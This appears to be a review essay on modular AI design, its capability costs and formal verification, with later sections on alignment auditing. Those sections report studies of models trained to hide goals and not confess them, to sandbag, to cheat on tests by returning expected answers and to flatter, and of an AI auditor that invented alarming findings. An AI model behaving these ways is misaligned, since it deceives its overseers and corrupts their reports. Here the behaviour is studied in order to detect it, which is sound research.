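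Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to larger proofs is the way unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose ten components each add an unexplained error of plus or minus 1. The total is typically about 3 if the signs are random, but the proof has to allow for 10 if nobody knows how the errors combine. The guarantee for the whole system can therefore be worthless even when each component is nearly understood, which is the difficulty Wentworth describes. Interfaces that round their values can help, because rounding can remove a small error before it reaches the next module, as it does in a logic gate.

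*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of calculation. Grading explanations this way doesn't require a large network. The networks in the 2024 study had a single layer with no feed-forward stage.

### Proving the code between the modules

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on the compact proofs, later worked on proofs about ordinary software. This matters for modular AI because conventional code usually joins the modules. It takes the median of sensor readings, converts units, passes messages between agents, and enforces permissions. Unlike a trained network, such code follows rules that a person can read.

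Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had earlier taken 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

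Fuzz tests feed random inputs to a library to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), proofs show that 239 existing test programs of this kind exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. Within days, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. That proof covers the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

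A proof that code never crashes does not show that the code does its job. A program that passes a distance in feet to a brake module designed for meters may run without any error. For a modular AI system, a more useful theorem would be that the joining code delivers only the declared values, in the declared units, to the declared module. This would rule out side channels in the code, though not information hidden inside the values. The no-crash proofs do not include this property, but these methods could probably prove it, since it is easy to write down and involves no neural network.

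Some of this work has already reached the software that runs AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to translate the company's toolkit for building agents into formal logic. This produced 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for errors that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this a good way to find bugs. But they point out that it doesn't yet prove the code correct, because the model wrote its own description of the code, and a proof covers only that description and the specification it was checked against.

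## How much capability does imposed structure cost?

Proving that an existing program never crashes doesn't make it slower or less capable, but making a neural network easier to check usually means building a different network, which may perform worse or cost more to train. A company that competes on performance may reject a modular design if the performance loss or added expense is too large.

### Four kinds of cost

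The most obvious drawback of imposed structure is lower accuracy at the same model size. For example, Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models misidentified more birds than an ordinary network did. If the concept list is incomplete, more training can't close such a gap.

In other cases, developers can recover the lost accuracy by making the structured model larger or training it longer. Researchers usually express the extra computation this takes as a multiple of what an ordinary model needs to reach the same performance.

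Some designs also need people to label what each module should output. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues built a traffic sign classifier from small, separately trained networks that each detect one feature, such as a red border or the digit 5. Labelling took little work because signs of the same type share the same features, so one table of 1,849 entries (43 sign types by 43 features) covers every photograph. Whole street scenes have no such table, so someone has to label each image separately.

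Finally, developers may have to give up a training method, because a separately trained module can't learn from errors that appear only in the complete system. BAR, for example, had to relax the separation of its experts before reinforcement learning on mathematics would work.

### Comparing like with like

To measure how much capability imposed structure takes away, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in structure, with the same data, computation and effort to find good settings. Few published comparisons keep all three equal. Steerling-8B and its peers, for example, differed in both data and computation. Heidemann and colleagues report that their classifier identified 97.66% of signs correctly, but they give no figure for an ordinary network. They do show that the best accuracy fell to 96.53% under a stricter interface, where the modules could pass only yes or no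 instead of a confidence value.

Models with similar test scores can also differ in how much computation they needed for training. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that must repeatedly re-encode its hidden state using a few features from a very large, fixed list. With 1.3 billion parameters, the model scored 38.5% on HellaSwag, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 37.0%. But the structured model had trained on 20 billion tokens and the ordinary one on only 3 billion, because the researchers had matched the two on loss. They estimate that their design needs 8 to 14 times as much computation to reach a similar level of performance.

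Equal tuning is even harder to arrange. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for ordinary transformers, so a new design may look worse than it is. But inventors of a design have more reason to tune it than to tune the model they compare it with.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, controlled more of these factors. They trained 35 small language models on the same children's stories in the same order. The models differed in the width of their feed-forward layers, M, and in the number of neurons that could be active at once in each layer, K. The final loss roughly followed the formula

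loss = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger readable models may be practical. However, the factor of 2.3 is only the extra width needed to tighten an existing limit. Their main model, with K at 8, had eight times as many neurons per layer as the unrestricted model with the same loss.

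The restriction did make the neurons much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the restricted model and 60.5% for the unrestricted one, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed structure on individual connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. A zero weight is the same as a missing connection, so each neuron can exchange information with only a few others.

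After every training step, their program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and steadily fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. The training algorithm still computes an update for every weight, so a weight that was set to zero can return if its update is large enough. A second, milder rule allows only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be active.

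To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do the job:

1. An algorithm learns which nodes (neurons and other single values) to remove. It balances errors on the task against the number of nodes it keeps.
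2. It fixes each removed node at its average value over the training text, so the node no longer responds to the input.
3. It stops at a set level of performance, a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. The researchers count the connections between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean over all 20 tasks. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections would have a mean of 100.

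The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the text.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

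At a fixed total size, zeroing more weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Larger models had a better tradeoff. When the researchers widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both its predictions and its readability improved. There were more places for connections, and each neuron had fewer of them. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an obstacle.

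Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in units designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, so the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use the slower units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but argue that even specialized chips could not close it, because fetching weights one by one takes extra wiring.

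They therefore think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for the same patterns in stronger models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with small networks translating between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type.

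### What the extra computation buys

Later work raises doubts about the measure of circuit size. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them, and results on the third were mixed. Drori then used the pruning algorithm to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

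The model had no reason to learn the absurd rule, so the algorithm must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things. In another test, many of the circuits failed whenever a sentence named two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of such sentences right, so an auditor who trusted one of these circuits would misjudge the model. Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which usually gives smaller circuits and may make them less faithful.

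In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the sparse model's connections still have no short description that works.

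Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than the comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons in an ordinary language model were enough to control whether its verbs agreed with their subjects. Their method requires no extra training compute. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the circuit sizes aren't comparable, but better tools for ordinary models would weaken the case for using 100 times more compute.

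### The costs side by side

The table gives one measured or estimated loss of capability for each approach. The tasks and comparison models differ, so the figures show only roughly how large each loss is.

| Approach | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, trained independently | 6.5 points more birds misidentified | Ordinary network, same photographs |
| Concept module in a language model (Steerling-8B) | About 6 points on benchmarks | Six open models with more computation |
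| Experts grouped by document (EMO) | Up to 1.9 points on benchmarks | Standard mixture, same amount of text |
| Separately trained experts (BAR) | 1.4 points on average | Joint retraining on the same data |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% to 6% more computation | Training without masking, equal general performance |
| Formula extracted from a graph network | 29% larger error on training data | The network it came from |
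| Factored decomposition | 4.2 points fewer correct answers | Chain of thought, same model |
| Sparse features in every layer (Mack and colleagues) | 8 to 14 times the computation | Dense model, similar loss |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Dense model, comparable ability |

The smallest capability losses in language models come from methods that control which data an expert learns from or which experts run together, but don't restrict how each expert computes. The two largest come from methods that restrict the features or connections inside every layer. An auditor who wants to know how a model computes its answers therefore can't assume that the loss will be as small as it is for EMO or BAR.

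### Self-driving cars

Carmakers and their suppliers have faced this choice in building commercial products. The older design for a self-driving car is a pipeline of separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, once used separate models for detecting pedestrians and for recognizing when a light turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

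In early systems, programmers also chose what information the modules passed to each other about an object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. People could read this information, but here too the concepts were incomplete, so they left out details that mattered. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-head Dmitri Dolgov says that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

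Tesla replaced its modular code with a single network trained end to end. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular version was much easier to debug, but that the company found it very hard to write human values into code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he contrasts Tesla's approach with rival systems that separate perception, planning and control. The British company Wayve also trains a single network end to end and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities.

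Waymo now trains its system end to end too, but has kept some modules. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to locate objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Waymo uses errors in that path to train the first two modules as well as the third.

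These modules exchange readable descriptions of objects and roads, but also lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. In a concept bottleneck model, those numbers would count as a side channel. An engineer who knows what is in a scene can check whether the object list is complete, but can't tell from the list alone whether the planner used it.

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer of software checks each path the learned planner proposes. The check doesn't require an explanation of why the planner chose the path. According to Waymo, the readable descriptions help make such checks possible while the car is driving. To the extent that the layer relies on these descriptions, it can reject a path that would hit a listed pedestrian but not one that would hit a pedestrian the system missed.

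Other designs make the readable output optional. *OccVLA* (2025) describes a driving model that learns to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The model can skip this prediction while driving, so it adds no computation. But if the car drives equally well without the prediction, its driving does not depend on that output, so checking the output gives little evidence of why the car turned. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the outputs of a driving model's perception, prediction and planning to generate explanations in ordinary language. This ties the explanation to the model's internal results more closely than a description of the camera images would, but the text still comes from another trained network.

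### What the driving evidence can settle

Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. The Axios interview gives no figures for this comparison, and Axios notes that stricter standards would favor Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles without a human driver. That is evidence for the whole service, including its sensors and maps. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so even a fair comparison of the two companies' safety records could not isolate the effect of modules.

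The designs may also differ less than the companies suggest. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system", and expects Wayve to need more separately testable parts as it brings its technology to market. It also reports the main engineering argument for modules, which is that a company must be able to show that its car is safe, and this is hard with a black box.

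According to Heidemann and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for repeated cycles of choosing data and a design, testing the result, and tracing the causes of failures. They propose modules as one way to reduce the work in those cycles, because engineers can repair one part without retraining the rest. In their classifier, a warning sign had the same description as a yield sign if the module for its symbol failed, because both signs were triangular. They replaced "triangular" with separate features for triangles that point up and down, so that three modules had to fail before the descriptions became identical. Retraining four weak modules on additional data raised overall accuracy from 97.66% to 97.83%.

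Engineers can also put the structure outside the learned model. According to a reader of the Understanding AI article, Comma.ai's driver assistance system uses a separate safety processor to check the commands that an end-to-end network sends to the car. The reader argues that only this processor needs validation at the hardware level. This design doesn't constrain how the network is trained, but the processor can enforce only rules that someone can write down, such as a limit on how sharply the car may steer.

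## Do auditors do better with a modular model than with an ordinary one?

Developers who accept the drawbacks of a modular structure hope that it will make faults easier for auditors to find. No published study has tested this directly, by hiding the same fault in both a modular and an ordinary AI system and comparing what auditors find. A few studies come close, and others show how well auditors already do with ordinary models.

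### A fair comparison

To test this, researchers would plant the same fault in a modular model and an ordinary model of equal capability, and keep clean copies of each. Auditors who don't know which models are faulty, or what the fault is, would then examine them all under the same conditions. The researchers would compare how many faults the auditors find, how long they take, and how many false alarms they raise with each type of model.

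The result could depend on where researchers put the fault. Suppose they make an x-ray model rely on scanner type. In a concept bottleneck model, they could put this fault in the label predictor, where an auditor might read it from the weights. They could also put it in the concept scores, as leakage, or in the encoder, which is as opaque as any other network. Testing only faults in the label predictor would favor the modular design.

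How researchers plant a fault also affects how easily auditors find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Even so, the quirks were much easier to find in some versions than in others with tools that read the models' internals. Quirks blended into a model's original training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. A comparison between modular and ordinary models therefore needs several planting methods, or its results may reflect the method instead of the design.

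Auditors need clean copies, models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for its investigations of other models. Under two simple reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Even under a better scheme, false alarms stayed rare only if the training included clean models.

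The test also has to be large. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team of auditors tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team couldn't repeat the contest once it knew the answers, so the contest could not produce detection rates. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise in the detection rate from 58% to 75% would take about 120 faulty models of each design, although planting matching faults in both designs would probably reduce that number. AI auditors make a test of this size practical because each new session starts without knowledge of the answers.

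### The closest published test

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in four kinds of model that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Two of the four, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, are readable by design. They use a separate curve for most inputs, allow a few interactions between pairs of inputs, and add up the results. Each curve resembles a small module that outputs one number.

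The researchers trained the models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. They made 24 faulty copies and kept 8 clean models. Some faults made a model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, examined every model three times. It could send the model any invented patient and receive a prediction, but it could not inspect the model's internals. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

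| Model | Accuracy | Audits that found the fault | Problems reported per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

The auditor found almost everything, with a median time of 16 minutes, so no design could do much better than the others. It failed only on a logistic regression, where it missed the weakest reversed risk factor in all three audits.

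False alarms varied much more between models, but not according to how readable the models were. Of the reports that could be checked, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these failures described real but small jumps in risk. The boosting machine and the trees predict in steps, so the auditor had many such jumps to report. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted fault was nearly always first on the list, which would help a person sorting through it.

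This experiment can't show whether reading a modular structure helps, because the auditor never saw one. Liu and Yang also added each fault to the finished model's output, so inspecting a readable model's curves would not have revealed it. Their results show that an auditor may not need to look inside a small model. When they let the auditor see the weights of two clean neural networks, its descriptions of them barely improved. They had reached the same conclusion in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study of simulated networks with up to about 38,000 weights.

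### Do concepts help people catch errors?

Researchers have tested concept bottleneck models with people, but the participants used the models as advisers on individual cases and did not audit them. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited 705 participants for two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they distinguished between two species of sparrow. Each person saw ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer, a third also saw its six concepts, and a fourth could change the concepts and see how the answer changed.

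On the emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing the concepts as well raised it to 83%, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The concepts did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who saw only its answer classified 55% of those emails correctly, while people who also saw fixed concepts classified 68% correctly. An auditor would hope for this effect, but each person saw only two such emails and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047).

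Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found benefits only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people changed the concepts. Participants chose whether to make changes, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people play blackjack. Concept explanations made participants agree with the model more often but did not make them significantly more accurate. Changing concepts often increased their trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option changed a concept.

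*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) offers a theoretical reason for these modest results. It argues that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do, but can't help them recognize its mistakes unless they bring some knowledge of their own. For example, someone told that the model detected a striped chest can catch an error only by looking at the bird and seeing no stripes. That may be why easily identified concepts worked best.

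A model can also have too many concepts for an auditor to review unaided. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study in which people had to recognize 8, 16 or 32 concepts and use them to predict a model's output. Furby and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer to see no more than 32. The skin model had 22 concepts, but Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 labeled concepts, so an auditor would need software to select the relevant ones.

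### Tracing harmful answers in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has demonstrated such an audit on its own model. For a harmful answer, the software lists the concepts that contributed most and searches 11 billion passages of training text for those closest in meaning. Closeness in meaning doesn't show that a passage taught the model anything. The published matches for the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" are about Abraham Lincoln.

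Guide Labs then suppressed concepts that were active in the model's harmful answers and copied the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto other answers. Together, these edits reduced the share of dangerous requests in a test set that got harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The company reports that this worked better than fine-tuning (further training) a similar-sized LLaMA model on 10,000 corrected examples.

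The edits clearly affect what the model writes, but this is weak evidence that the audit works. Copying a refusal works whether or not anyone has identified the concepts behind the harmful answer. Guide Labs also started with answers it already knew were harmful, whereas an auditor usually has to discover the problem. It planted no faults, used no blinded auditors, and gave no one an ordinary model to audit for comparison. The company says it concentrated on safety rather than broader capabilities, so the figures don't measure how often the edited model would refuse a harmless request.

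### The benchmark to beat

Auditors of ordinary language models have already tried the harder task of finding a fault nobody has described to them. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with its target and use one additional tool, then had to submit ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any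 guess was right.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Target continues many varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor supplies the opening words of many varied replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

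The three best tools each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts, and did not look inside the target model. Tools that read or changed internal values raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four points on the targets trained most strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall.

The auditor struggled partly because it often failed to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of competition problems, a good lead, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles instead. A labeled concept in a modular model would also be only a clue, and an auditor could similarly fail to follow it up.

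All the chat-based tools also work on a modular model. On targets like these, named modules would therefore have to raise the success rate above 58%, not just above 35.5%, to be worth adding. Newer methods will probably raise that threshold. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 until its audits were about as good as those of Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal state in words and a third to reconstruct the state from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Agents with this tool outperformed those without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

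Auditors' scores on planted faults may not predict their success on natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors using only conversation found planted biases far more often in models that tended to mention those biases (a correlation of 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones.

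Auditors may also come to learn less from talking to models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes tools that read a model's internals more important, but it favors modular models only if their internals are easier to use.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

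The case for imposed structure depends on ordinary internals being hard to read, which several researchers disputed in late 2026. One was Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped document the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread such examples.

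Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change.

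On this account, a neuron usually gains a new meaning by extending an old one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included.

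*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easier. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

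Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's hidden state. One neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs, because it fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that single facts are usually spread over many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

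In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Their method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so it works only if a clean original is available.

Even clean neurons may be too numerous for people to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that auditors most need to anticipate behavior in new situations, where descriptions based on familiar text may not hold.

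### Readable parts without an interface

If these findings hold up, they weaken the argument for designs whose main benefit is readable units. A weight-sparse transformer needs at least 100 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, which is hard to justify if auditors can read most of the ordinary model's neurons anyway. Cammarata also found dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally clean, which counts against choosing a mixture of experts for its readability.

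But a readable neuron lacks a module's declared interface. The "John" neuron reads from a hidden state of thousands of numbers and adds its output to the same state, which every later layer can read. An auditor can learn from the neuron's description what it usually adds, but the description doesn't limit which parts of the network use that information or prevent other neurons from carrying it too. To prove that an x-ray model ignores scanner type, an auditor would have to rule out every route by which scanner type could affect the output, and neuron labels don't rule out any of them.

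In a sealed concept bottleneck, information can reach the output only through the model's concepts. Steerling-8B and mixture-of-experts models, like ordinary models, don't have this restriction. For an auditor, the realistic alternative to those two designs is an ordinary model with well-described neurons, and researchers have not yet tested which makes faults easier to find.
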